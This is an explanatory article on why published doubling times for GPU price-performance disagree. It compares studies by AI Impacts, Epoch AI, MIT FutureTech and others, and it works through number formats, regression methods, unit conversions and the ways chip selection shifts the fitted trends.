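# Why published doubling times for GPU price-performance disagree

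## What a doubling time measures and which figures have been published

GPU price-performance is the computing speed a buyer gets per dollar spent on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that carries out many arithmetic operations in parallel. GPUs are the standard hardware for training AI systems, and forecasters of AI progress watch their price closely. Researchers usually express the pace of improvement as a doubling time, the number of years speed per dollar takes to double if it grows at a constant rate. Published doubling times range from under 1.5 years to slightly more than 5.

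### Speed, price and number format

Speed here means floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides a chip's FLOP/s by its price, converted to 2024 dollars. The ratio excludes the cost of running the chip.

The speed used is peak performance, the highest speed the chip could theoretically reach, which is calculated from its design. *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), from AI Impacts, a project that studies long-run trends in AI, quotes the calculation for Nvidia's K40. That chip has 15 processing blocks, each with 64 high-precision arithmetic units. Each unit can complete one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 745 million cycles per second, so the peak is 15 × 64 × 2 × 745 million,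 or 1.43 trillion FLOP/s. Real programs fall short of this. AI training typically reaches 20% to 70% of peak, according to *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), from the research institute Epoch AI.

Most estimates use the launch price, the chip's price when it first went on sale. Makers announce launch prices for consumer graphics cards, but Nvidia usually does not announce them for data-centre chips. Large buyers of those chips also negotiate their own deals, so researchers have to collect or estimate a figure. Some studies instead use the prices that shops and resellers asked later.

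A chip has several peak speeds, one for each number format it supports. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. FP16 uses 16 bits, which is less precise but good enough for much of AI, and its circuits are smaller, so a chip can fit more of them. In 2017 Nvidia increased speed further with the tensor core, a unit that does only matrix arithmetic. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, MIT FutureTech, 2026), the first tensor cores multiplied two 4-by-4 grids of FP16 numbers and added a third grid in one clock cycle. That takes 64 fused multiply-adds, each of which is a multiplication and an addition done as one step.

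A GPU's price-performance depends heavily on the number format used to measure it. The tensor cores in Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip peak at about 990 trillion FP16 operations per second, roughly 15 times the chip's FP32 speed. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that buyers had paid about $30,000 for an H100 in 2023. At that price, it offered about 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar in FP16 and 2.2 billion in FP32.

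### From a fitted line to a doubling time

Most of the studies assume that price-performance P grows exponentially with time t, measured in years. Del Sozzo and colleagues write the model as

P(t) = α · e^(βt)

and take logarithms of both sides:

ln P(t) = ln α + βt

On a logarithmic scale the trend is now a straight line, and ordinary regression finds the slope β that best fits the chips. The intercept, ln α, sets only the level. The rest is conversion:

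- yearly growth: g = e^β − 1
- doubling time: ln 2 / β = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)
- time for a tenfold gain: ln 10 / ln(1 + g)

The doubling time is 0.301 times the tenfold time, so a tenfold gain in 10 years means a doubling every 3 years. Some authors prefer orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which is log₁₀(1 + g), where g is the annual growth rate. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) can show the same trend as growth of 1.49 times a year, a doubling every 1.7 years or 0.17 orders of magnitude a year.

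A doubling time depends only on the growth rate, so multiplying every chip's figure by the same constant doesn't change it. For example, Epoch AI's 2023 study reports total operations per dollar over an assumed two-year life instead of speed per dollar, which multiplies each purchased chip's figure by the same 63 million seconds.

A fitted slope can differ from a before-and-after comparison. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, the average dollar spent on chips bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025. Growth between those two quarters was about 40% a year, which gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. The regression through all twelve quarters gives 49% and 1.7 years, because the series was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then climbed steeply.

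### A 24% fall is a 31.6% rise

Some authors track speed per dollar, which goes up, and others track dollars per unit of speed, which goes down. The percentages are not interchangeable. If the price of a unit of speed falls by a fraction d each year, then speed per dollar grows by

g = 1/(1 − d) − 1

Suppose d, the yearly fall in price, is 24%. Computing speed that cost $100 last year costs $76 now, so $100 buys 100/76 = 1.316 times as much. Price-performance therefore rises 31.6% a year and doubles in 2.5 years. Mistaking the 24% fall for a 24% rise would give a doubling time of 3.2 years. The difference between the percentage fall in price and the percentage rise in price-performance grows as prices fall faster. For example, a 46% yearly fall in price, which AI Impacts found for one series, is an 85% yearly rise in price-performance.

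Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a study of generative AI and productivity by Baily and colleagues, which reported that the price of GPU speed falls by about 24% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues' own FP32 result is a 31.3% yearly rise in speed per dollar. These are almost the same trend, because a 24% fall in price gives about 32% more speed per dollar. However, the studies cover very different chips and disagree about how fast speed and price each changed.

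Baily and colleagues also report, as Del Sozzo and colleagues cite them, that chip speed rose 23% a year while chip prices fell 1%. Together, these figures would imply a 24% *rise* in speed per dollar (1.23/0.99 = 1.24), which is a fall of only 19.5% in price per unit of speed and a doubling time of 3.2 years. The averages may not combine this simply, so the calculation is grounds only for suspicion.

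One published figure seems to be a transcription error. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), published by Epoch AI, estimated that speed per dollar rises 30% a year, which means it doubles every 2.6 years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual compendium of AI statistics, listed hardware costs as falling 30% a year. Taken literally, that is a 43% annual rise in speed per dollar and a doubling every 1.9 years. The editors probably reversed Epoch AI's figure, but they may instead have calculated theirs from chip speed, which the same passage lists as growing 43% a year. At constant chip prices, that growth would cut the cost of speed by 30%. This explanation seems less likely because data-centre chips have been getting more expensive.

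### What depends on the number

Forecasters use the doubling time to estimate what a given amount of computation will cost. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, which used estimates of the computation needed to train very capable AI to forecast when such training might become affordable. As Epoch AI interpreted the draft in 2022, Cotra assumed that price-performance would double roughly every 2.5 years around 2025. That was faster than the doubling every 3 to 4 years she gave for about 2008 to 2018, but slower than the historical pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip.

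Computation that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in ten years if price-performance doubled every 1.5 years, about $6 million with Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years, and about $26 million with 5.1 years, the slowest published figure.

Doubling times are also used to estimate what past systems cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* applies the GPU price-performance trend to 124 AI systems from 2009 to 2022 and estimates that the cost of a final training run grew about 3.2-fold a year. Doubling times also affect estimates of how long current growth in training compute can last. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast of training compute, estimates that the raw speed of the largest training systems grows about 3.55-fold a year, and uses Epoch AI's figure of a 1.39-fold yearly gain in price-performance (a doubling every 2.1 years). At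 those rates, spending on chips must grow about 2.6-fold a year to sustain the growth in speed. If price-performance doubled only every 5.1 years, spending would have to grow 3.1-fold a year.

### The published figures

The table converts the main estimates to doubling times. AI Impacts made two sets, one from launch prices and one from later shop prices. Epoch AI has published four estimates since 2022. The first fitted a general list of GPUs and some subsets of it, and the second covered chips used in notable AI work. The third, by Rahman, divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight. The latest averages over all buyers' spending in each quarter and measures speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

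The two oldest entries are the economist William Nordhaus's 2001 estimate for computers built on general-purpose processors (CPUs) and a 2018 estimate by the Median Group, a small research organisation. Both come from Epoch AI's 2022 survey of earlier work. A dash marks a detail that the source does not state.

| Source | Chips | Dates | Price | Number format | Dollars | Fitting method | Doubling time (years) |
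|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus 2001 | CPU-based computers | — | — | Instructions per second | — | — | 1.6 |
| Median Group 2018 | GPUs | — | — | FP32 | — | — | 1.5 |
| AI Impacts 2020 | Best GPU at each date | 2007–2020 | Launch | FP32 | 2019 | Exponential fit to running best | 3.8 |
| AI Impacts 2020 | Best GPU at each date | 2014–2020 | Launch | FP16 | 2019 | Exponential fit to running best | 2.4 |
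| AI Impacts 2020 | Best GPU at each date | 2014–2020 | Launch | FP16, fused multiply-add | 2019 | Exponential fit to running best | 1.2 |
| AI Impacts 2020 | GPUs on sale at each date | 2011–2020 | Post-launch | FP32 | 2019 | Exponential fit to cheapest offers, lowest 5% removed | 5.1 |
| AI Impacts 2020 | GPUs on sale at each date | 2015–2020 | Post-launch | FP16 | 2019 | Same | 3.0 |
| AI Impacts 2020 | GPUs on sale at each date | 2015–2020 | Post-launch | FP16, fused multiply-add | 2019 | Same | 1.4 |
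| Epoch AI 2022 | 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | From two earlier datasets | FP32 | — | Log-linear fit | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI 2022 | 91 of these GPUs | 2006–2021 | Same | FP16 | — | Log-linear fit | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI 2022 | 26 GPUs used in AI research | 2006–2021 | Same | FP32 | — | Log-linear fit | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI 2022 | 57 GPUs, the best in each month | 2006–2021 | Same | FP32 | — | Log-linear fit | 3.0 |
| Epoch AI 2023 | 33 AI chips | 2010–2023 | Launch, or rental where there was none | FP32 | Real | Log-linear fit | 2.1 |
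| Rahman 2024 | Leading data-centre GPUs | — | Launch, with a share of the server | — | Real, 2022 | — | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI 2026 | 24 AI chips | 2023–2025 | Estimated purchase price | TPP | Real, 2025 | Log-linear fit to spending-weighted average | 1.7 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues 2026 | 68 Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | Launch | FP16 | Nominal | Log-linear fit | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues 2026 | The same 68 GPUs | 2007–2025 | Launch | FP32 | Nominal | Log-linear fit | 2.5 |

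AI Impacts rounds its post-launch result for fused multiply-adds from 4.5 years per tenfold fall to 5 in its headline, which would make the doubling time 1.5 years instead of 1.4. Epoch AI's 2022 survey lists the AI Impacts FP32 doubling time as 4.4 years, under the name of its main author, Asya Bergal, but AI Impacts' own best estimate of 17 years per tenfold fall converts to 5.1. The Median Group corrected its estimates after Epoch AI reported problems with them, and Epoch AI does not specify whether the 1.5-year figure dates from before or after the corrections.

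## Trends fitted to lists of chips at their launch prices

Most published doubling times use the same method. A researcher lists chips with their release dates, peak speeds and launch prices, divides each speed by its price, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the results over time. Each chip model counts equally, regardless of how many were sold.

### How the list sets the slope

Ordinary regression gives the growth rate as

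β = Σ(tᵢ − t̄) ln Pᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the release date of chip i, t̄ is the average release date of all the chips, and Pᵢ is the price-performance of chip i. The formula multiplies the logarithm of each chip's price-performance by the chip's distance in time from the average date. A chip released near the middle of the period therefore hardly affects the slope, while a chip from the first or last year affects it a lot.

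The kinds of chip on the list also matter, because their price-performance differs enormously at any one date. The chip with the best FP32 price-performance in Epoch AI's 2023 study was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, at about 67 billion FLOP/s per dollar. That is about 30 times the FP32 price-performance of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip at $30,000.

Suppose that gaming cards and data-centre chips both double their speed per dollar every 2.5 years, and that gaming cards always offer three times as much. If a list covering 15 years starts with only gaming cards and shifts steadily to only data-centre chips, the fitted growth rate drops by ln 3 / 15, or 0.073 a year, and the doubling time comes out at 3.4 years instead of 2.5. If the mix shifts the other way, the doubling time comes out at 2.0 years.

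### General graphics cards since 2006

Epoch AI's 2022 study used the largest list behind any of these estimates, made by merging two earlier collections. One, from the Median Group, had 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs. The other, from *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019), had 413 GPUs with prices, made by Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Sun and colleagues had collected specifications for more than 4,000 CPUs and GPUs to test whether Moore's law still held. They found that GPUs kept getting faster partly because makers raised clock frequencies and power limits and built larger chips. Larger chips generally cost more to make, so speed alone is a poor guide to speed per dollar.

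The two collections together had 636 entries. Epoch AI removed the duplicates, merged versions of a product with essentially identical specifications (the Tesla K40c and K40d count as one chip), and dropped everything released before 2006. That left 470 GPUs released up to 2021. A straight line fitted to their FP32 price-performance gives a doubling time of 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years.

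Epoch AI had speeds for 1,848 GPU models but prices for only about a quarter of them, so its price-performance trend leaves out most GPUs. The trend would be biased if the missing models had improved at a different rate. To test for this, Epoch AI fitted peak speed alone across all 1,848 models and found that speed rose at almost the same rate as it did among the models with prices. The models with prices tended to be faster, perhaps because more people use powerful cards and so record what they cost. The test is only partly reassuring because it doesn't measure whether the missing cards were good or bad value. Outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis because Epoch AI published its code but not the merged data.

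### The chips from before 2006

Starting in 2006 affects the fitted trend more than one would expect from the number of discarded chips. Epoch AI names 15 entries from earlier years, all from the Median Group's collection, including Nvidia's GeForce 2 and GeForce 3 cards. These would sit at the far left of the plot, where each point has the most influence on the slope.

Epoch AI dropped them for two main reasons. First, nobody could check their speeds. Of the 15 entries, only ATI's chip for the Xbox 360 games console had a published FLOP/s figure. It was unclear how the Median Group had obtained estimates for the others, and the points looked suspicious on the graph. Second, the early chips were a different kind of device. GPUs of that period had separate units for different graphics jobs, such as placing shapes and colouring pixels. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that Nvidia replaced these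 in 2006 with identical cores that could do either job. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, its software for running general calculations on GPUs. A FLOP/s figure for a GeForce 3 therefore describes a speed that few people could have used for anything but graphics.

The Median Group's own estimate, a doubling every 1.5 years in FP32, also depends on how it treated the early chips. At that rate, speed per dollar grows about 100-fold in ten years, compared with about 17-fold at Epoch AI's rate. The Median Group fitted a line to logarithms, as the other studies do, but it weighted each chip by the square root of its price-performance because the points did not appear to lie on a straight line. A chip with 100 times the price-performance of another therefore had ten times the weight, so the line followed the newest and best-value chips closely and could miss the oldest ones by a wide margin.

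If the points don't lie on a straight line, the growth rate changed over the period, and no single doubling time describes the whole period. The fitted figure mostly reflects the years that the weights favour. It is also unclear how much the problems that Epoch AI reported to the Median Group distorted the figure, because Epoch AI did not describe them publicly.

The gap between 1.5 and 2.46 years can't be divided among these causes, because Epoch AI started later, weighted the chips equally and added several hundred more of them in the same analysis. The Median Group's figure is still the weaker of the two, since it depended on speeds that nobody could verify and on a weighting that favoured one end of the data.

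### A 24% trend from two cards

The 24% yearly fall in the price of GPU speed, which Del Sozzo and colleagues compare with their own results, looks like another trend from a long list. Its source is TechPowerUp, an online database that covers laptop, gaming, workstation and data-centre GPUs. But the figure describes only two gaming cards, which Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, set side by side:

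| Card | Year given | Launch price | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Price per trillion FLOP/s | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 8800 GT | 2007 | $349 | 0.3 | $1,163 | 0.8 billion |
| GeForce RTX 4060 | 2024 | $299 | 15.1 | $20 | 18.9 billion |
| Yearly change | | −1% | 23% | −24% | 19% |

The 24% could be a compound fall in price, a compound rise in speed per dollar, or a log change, which is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two prices, divided by the number of years (β in the regression). The two cards show which it is, because each reading predicts a different 2024 price for a trillion FLOP/s that cost $1,163 in 2007.

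| Reading of "24%" | Predicted price after 17 years | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Price falls 24% a year, compounded | $11 | 2.5 |
| Log change of 24% a year | $20 | 2.9 |
| Speed per dollar rises 24% a year, compounded | $30 | 3.2 |

The actual price was $20, so the 24% is a log change. Baily and colleagues also print log changes for the growth in peak speed (23% a year, or 26% compounded) and in transistors (19%, or 20% compounded). Log changes add exactly, which is why a 1% fall in price and a 23% rise in speed make 24%.

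Between the two cards, the price of speed fell at a compound rate of 21% a year, so speed per dollar rose 27% a year, a doubling time of 2.9 years. Reading the 24% as a compound fall would imply a rise of about 32% a year, which makes the result look closer than it is to Del Sozzo and colleagues' 31.3% yearly rise for FP32.

An estimate from two points also depends heavily on its inputs. The $1,163 comes from dividing $349 by a speed rounded to one digit. Any speed between 0.25 and 0.35 trillion FLOP/s rounds to 0.3, so the doubling time could be anywhere from about 2.8 to 3.0 years. Nvidia began selling the RTX 4060 in mid-2023, and counting 16 years instead of 17 gives 2.7 years. The choice of cards matters far more than the rounding or the time span. If the second card were an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023, the doubling time in FP32 would be about 12 years, because the comparison would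 start with a cheap gaming card and end with an expensive data-centre chip.

Baily and colleagues chose a sensible pair, since both are gaming cards that sold for around $300. They also plotted price per unit of speed for many more GPUs in the database, fitted one line to Nvidia's cards and one to AMD's, and judged the pair representative of the broader trend. But the 24% is not the slope of either line. Del Sozzo and colleagues nevertheless present the 23% and 1% as averages for the whole dataset and contrast them with growth rates fitted to dozens of data-centre chips.

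*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) still repeats the prices and speeds of the two cards and describes the 24% as an average annual rate of price decline. A reader who takes that description literally will calculate a doubling time of 2.5 years.

### Chips that machine-learning researchers used

People who forecast AI care most about the chips that AI developers buy. To identify such chips for its 2022 study, Epoch AI took 75 papers that presented milestone machine-learning models and found 42 different GPUs in them. Its list of 470 GPUs included 26 of these, and their price-performance doubled every 2.07 years, compared with 2.46 years for the whole list.

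The interval for the 26 chips, 1.54 to 3.13 years, includes the slower figure, so the difference could be chance. Epoch AI also suspected that changes in which GPUs laboratories bought explained part of it. The older GPUs in the machine-learning papers were average value for their time, while the newest were among the best. Laboratories may have spent more over time on top GPUs, which would steepen the line even if the GPUs on the market improved no faster than before.

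If both groups of chips really doubled in price-performance every 2.46 years, the GPUs in the papers would only have to go from average value to a little over twice the average during the 15 years to produce a fitted doubling time of 2.07 years. The changing mix of gaming and data-centre chips has the same effect, but here the researchers who bought the chips changed the mix. For this reason, Epoch AI recommended about 2.5 years as the doubling time for the hardware itself, and considered anything below 2 or above 3 years implausible.

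Someone forecasting the cost of AI might still reasonably prefer the faster figure for the past, since it describes the chips that developers used. But it is a worse basis for predicting the future, because a laboratory that has already moved from average chips to the best ones can't make the same gain again.

Epoch AI examined the question again in 2023, using a list it built for the purpose of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023 that researchers had used in notable machine-learning work. The list included Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google rents out but does not sell. Epoch had a launch price for 33 of the chips or could work one out from rental prices. It found a doubling time of 2.1 years, with a range of 1.6 to 2.91. The range comes from bootstrapping, which means refitting the line to 1,000 random resamples of the chips and taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results.

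The 2023 result is close to the 2022 one, but it is not independent evidence. Both lists include only chips that AI researchers had adopted, so a change in buying habits would steepen both trend lines.

The two studies do disagree about the level of price-performance. In 2022, Epoch AI found the newest machine-learning GPUs among the best value on the market. In 2023, it found that machine-learning chips had historically offered less FP32 speed per dollar than other GPUs. It suggested that this was because FP32 figures leave out both the lower-precision arithmetic that machine-learning chips do best and the other features that buyers pay for. One such feature is the speed of the links between chips. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, about seven times as much as the standard connection allows. A developer who trains one model on thousands of chips needs that speed,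 so a gaming card with more FP32 speed per dollar can still be a poor choice for the job.

### Nvidia's data-centre chips alone

Del Sozzo and colleagues used an even narrower list of 102 chips, covering every data-centre GPU that Nvidia released from the mid-2000s to 2025 except its "superchips", which combine GPUs with a CPU.

Del Sozzo and colleagues chose Nvidia because it has over 90% of data-centre GPU sales. They chose data-centre chips partly because gaming and workstation cards vary in ways unrelated to computation, such as display and graphics features. Nvidia's 2020 generation alone produced more than 100 varieties. They also expect new designs to appear first in expensive products, which include data-centre chips. Their main complaint about Epoch AI's lists is that mixing many kinds of device gives too much weight to chips that few people use.

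The chips' speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year in FP16, doubling every 2.0 years, and 31.3% a year in FP32, doubling every 2.5 years. The FP16 figure depends heavily on how tensor cores are counted.

A list limited to one company's models still gives seldom-used chips the same weight as widely used ones. The 102 GPUs include six separately listed versions of the Tesla K40, from K40c to K40t, though Epoch AI had merged two of them in 2022. The list also mixes chips built purely for computation with others that Nvidia adapted from gaming and workstation designs. Launch prices run from $1,300 to $55,000, and a steady price trend explains only about half of the variation in them (R² = 0.54).

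Prices were also the hardest data to find, since Nvidia rarely announces them for these chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues searched GPU databases and other sources, including Epoch AI's dataset, and acknowledge that a "release price" for these chips is more a theoretical notion than a published number. They found prices for 68 GPUs and left the other 34 out of the price-performance fits.

The published growth rates allow a partial check on whether dropping the chips without prices matters. For any one set of chips, the log growth rate of speed is the sum of the log growth rates of speed per dollar and price. For the 68 GPUs with prices, FP32 speed per dollar grew at a log rate of 0.272 a year and price at 0.138, so speed grew at 0.410, or 50.7% a year compounded. Across all 102 GPUs, speed grew 51.4% a year. Dropping the chips without prices therefore barely changes the speed trend, although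 those chips could still have had different prices.

### Speed and price pull in opposite directions

The same arithmetic gives the price trends for the other lists, including some that their authors did not report. The next table shows the results for FP32, with every rate compounded yearly. The speed figure in the last row covers all 102 Nvidia chips.

| List | Period | Speed | Launch price | Speed per dollar | Doubling time (years) |
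|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 general GPUs | 2006–2021 | +35% | +2% | +33% | 2.5 |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | +41% | +1% | +40% | 2.1 |
| Two gaming cards | 2007–2024 | +26% | −1% | +27% | 2.9 |
| 68 Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | +51% | +15% | +31% | 2.5 |

The choice of chips considerably changes the growth in speed and price. Data-centre chips gained speed much faster than general GPUs, but their prices rose 15% a year, compared with 2% for general GPUs. The higher prices offset most of the extra speed, so the widest and narrowest of the long lists both give a price-performance doubling time of about 2.5 years.

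The agreement is partly luck, because the studies cover different periods and measure speed differently. Del Sozzo and colleagues use tensor-core speeds for FP32 from 2020 onwards, which raises their growth rate, while Epoch AI's 2022 figures exclude those speeds. Even so, the table shows why rapid speed gains in Nvidia's best-known chips are weak evidence of rapid gains in speed per dollar.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' narrower list suits a forecaster who wants to know what Nvidia's data-centre customers were offered. The wider lists involve less guesswork about prices, because they include gaming cards, whose makers announce launch prices. They also contain more chips, which makes the slope less sensitive to any single one, and they cover several companies, so the trend doesn't depend on the pricing decisions of just one.

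The last point has become more important as Nvidia's competitors have improved. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared each company's fastest data-centre chip year by year. Nvidia's chip was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in FP16 in 2017, but by 2025 AMD's was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. The speed of AMD's best chip relative to Nvidia's therefore grew about 24% a year, and a list of only Nvidia chips leaves out AMD's progress. The comparison did not include price, so it does not show whether AMD's speed per dollar also grew faster.

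## Trends fitted only to the best chip at each date

A fit to a whole list counts many chips that no informed buyer would have chosen. Some researchers therefore keep only the best chip at each date and fit a line through those. The results look comparable because people call all of them the frontier, but the word can mean any of these:

- The running best is the highest price-performance that any chip has offered up to a given date. It rises or stays level but never falls, because a record stands until a better chip appears.
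- The best chip of each month is the one with the highest price-performance among that month's chips. If only new releases count, this series can fall, since a poor month can follow a good one.
- The fastest chip of each year is the one with the highest speed, whatever it costs. Price plays no part in the choice, although it does affect the price-performance that researchers then calculate for the chosen chip.

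### The best value so far

For every tenth day from late 2007 to January 2020, AI Impacts found the lowest launch price per FP32 FLOP/s up to that date, in 2019 dollars. This minimum fell about 17% a year, or tenfold in 12.5 years, so price-performance doubled about every 3.8 years.

The best price-performance to date improves in steps, so the fitted slope depends on where the series stops. The lowest price per FLOP/s stagnated from early 2009 to 2011. It reached $0.03 per billion FLOP/s in 2017 and had not fallen further by January 2020. AI Impacts thought the second plateau might be no more meaningful than the first.

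The second plateau still slows the trend. The study's notes give a minimum price of $0.000135 per unit of speed at the start of 2011, which fits the other figures only if the unit is a million FLOP/s. On that reading, the price fell about 4.5-fold, from $0.135 to $0.03 per billion FLOP/s. The doubling time would be about 3 years if the series ended when the price reached $0.03 in 2017, but it is about 4.1 years if the series ends in January 2020. The longer time matches the tenfold fall every 13.5 years that AI Impacts fitted for 2011 to 2019.

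A running best also depends on very few chips, so a missing or mistaken entry matters more than it would in a trend fitted to many chips. If the data lack a good-value chip from the early years, the series starts too low and the trend looks too fast. If they lack a recent one, the trend looks too slow. A mistakenly low price sets a false record that stands until another chip beats it.

AI Impacts found a steep fall in price before late 2007, but attributed it to a lack of data and left that period out of the fit. To guard against missing recent chips, it offered the roughly 750 members of a Facebook group $20 for finding a GPU that beat the $0.03 minimum. Nobody had claimed the money after two months. This is weak evidence that the minimum was correct, though a single cheaper card would have been enough to disprove it.

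AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) used archived copies of a list of best-value GPUs from Passmark, a benchmarking site. The highest scores appeared in some copies and were missing from later ones. This suggested that some were false, because a real advance on sale in 2012 should still have been available in 2013. AI Impacts therefore followed the 95th percentile of the top 50 cards instead of the best one. Price-performance in that series doubled every 3.7 years, close to the later figure of 3.8 years, though the series used benchmark scores for speed and prices from the date of each copy.

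Steven Ponce's chart of the running best among 51 GPUs in Epoch AI's data shows a faster trend. The best price-performance, in 2024 dollars, rose from about 500 million FLOP/s per dollar for Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280 in 2008 to more than 50 billion for AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX in 2022. That is a roughly 100-fold gain in 14 years, or a doubling every 2.1 years.

Most of the difference from AI Impacts comes from the starting point. The data, which Our World in Data also uses, cover only GPUs that developers used for AI or that makers designed for it, and the GTX 280 was poor value for its time. On AI Impacts' broader list, the best launch price at the start of 2011 works out at about 6 billion FLOP/s per 2024 dollar, 12 times the GTX 280's figure from less than three years earlier. At AI Impacts' rate, the best value available should have less than doubled in that time. From the 2011 figure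 to the 2022 Radeon card, price-performance rose roughly eightfold in nearly 12 years, a doubling time of a little under 4 years. This comparison mixes two lists and uses only two points, but it suggests that AI Impacts' trend continued after its data ended.

### The best chip of each month

Epoch AI's 2022 study selected the GPUs with the highest FP32 price-performance in each month, 57 in total. Their price-performance doubled every 2.95 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.54 to 3.52 years, compared with 2.46 years for all 470 GPUs.

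Epoch AI's description is unclear about whether each month's best chip for price-performance had to beat every GPU already on the market or only the others released that month. The number of chips suggests it was compared only with that month's releases. The study selected 57 chips this way, and also 57 when it picked the fastest GPU of each month. Taking one chip from every month with a launch would give the same count both times. Two lists of record-holders would be the same length only by coincidence, since a chip can break the record for speed without breaking the one for value.

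The 2.95-year figure is therefore probably not a trend in the running best, and some of the 57 GPUs may have been worse value than older ones still on sale. The price-performance of each month's best chip also depends on how many chips came out that month, because the best of ten chips usually beats the average by more than the best of three. If the logarithms of price-performance follow a bell curve whose standard deviation corresponds to a factor of two, the best of ten chips would typically offer about 1.6 times as much speed per dollar as the best of three. A decline in the number of launches over the years would therefore slow the monthly trend even if the hardware improved as fast as before.

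Epoch AI describes the gap between 2.95 and 2.46 years as statistically significant, but the result is borderline. The intervals for the two figures overlap slightly, which doesn't by itself rule out a significant difference. If the two fits are independent, the growth rates differ by about 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance.

### The fastest chip at any price

Del Sozzo and colleagues chose one Nvidia data-centre GPU a year, for a total of 18 between 2007 and 2025. They averaged each chip's peak speeds in FP16, FP32 and FP64 (a 64-bit format for scientific work) and each year picked the chip with the highest average among those with a known launch price. FP16 speed determined most of the choices because it makes up most of the average. The selected chips averaged 410 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, 198 trillion in FP32 and about 20 trillion in FP64.

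A trend fitted to the best chip of each year needs a data point every year, even when Nvidia has no new design. The chips selected for 2017, 2018 and 2019 were all versions of the V100, and those selected for the nine years from 2017 to 2025 came from only five generations.

The launch prices of these chips rose 22.7% a year, doubling every 3.4 years, compared with 14.8% a year for all data-centre GPUs with known prices. Epoch AI's 2026 data show a similar rise of about 21% a year over nine years, with Nvidia's GB300 costing about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars as the P100 did at its 2016 launch.

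The fastest chips gained speed more quickly than GPUs overall, but not by enough to offset their faster-rising prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed grew 68.7% a year for the fastest chip of each year and 62.3% for all 102 GPUs. The fastest chips' prices rose 22.7% a year, so their speed per dollar rose 37.5% a year (1.687 / 1.227), compared with 40.8% for all the chips with prices. Across the measures of speed and memory per dollar that they compared, growth was 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points a year slower for the fastest chips.

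The difference in price growth is much firmer than the difference in value. A standard error for a fitted growth rate follows from the number of chips n and the fit's R², the share of the variation that the trend explains:

SE(β) = β · √[(1/R² − 1) / (n − 2)]

For the 18 yearly winners, R² is 0.93 for FP16 speed per dollar, so the standard error is about 3 percentage points of yearly growth. The gap in growth between the winners and the full list is no larger than that, so it could easily be chance. By the same formula, the gap in price growth is more than three standard errors. Nvidia's fastest chips almost certainly rose in price faster than its data-centre range as a whole, but it is much less certain that their speed per dollar improved more slowly.

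The next table compares the selected chips with the full lists they came from. The doubling times for the fastest chips are calculated from the published growth in speed and price.

| Selection | Source | Number format | Selected chips (years) | Full list (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running best | AI Impacts | FP32 | 3.8 | — |
| Best chip of each month | Epoch AI 2022 | FP32 | 2.95 | 2.46 |
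| Fastest chip of each year | Del Sozzo and colleagues | FP16 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Fastest chip of each year | Del Sozzo and colleagues | FP32 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

### How a list can improve faster than its best chip

The best chips improved more slowly than the lists they came from. An invented catalogue of eight chips shows how this can happen. One maker sells gaming cards, another data-centre chips and a third budget cards, and each launches a new version every three years. The budget maker leaves the market before year 6.

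| Chip | Year | Kind | Speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Launch price | Billion FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Gaming | 2 | $500 | 4 |
| B | 0 | Data-centre | 4 | $2,000 | 2 |
| C | 0 | Budget | 0.2 | $200 | 1 |
| D | 3 | Gaming | 4 | $500 | 8 |
| E | 3 | Data-centre | 14 | $4,000 | 3.5 |
| F | 3 | Budget | 0.8 | $200 | 4 |
| G | 6 | Gaming | 8 | $500 | 16 |
| H | 6 | Data-centre | 48 | $8,000 | 6 |

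The gaming card is always the best value and the data-centre chip is always the fastest. Fitting a log-linear trend to each selection gives three different doubling times from one catalogue:

| Chips in the fit | Yearly growth in speed per dollar | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 31% | 2.6 |
| Running best (A, D, G) | 26% | 3.0 |
| Fastest of each launch year (B, E, H) | 20% | 3.8 |

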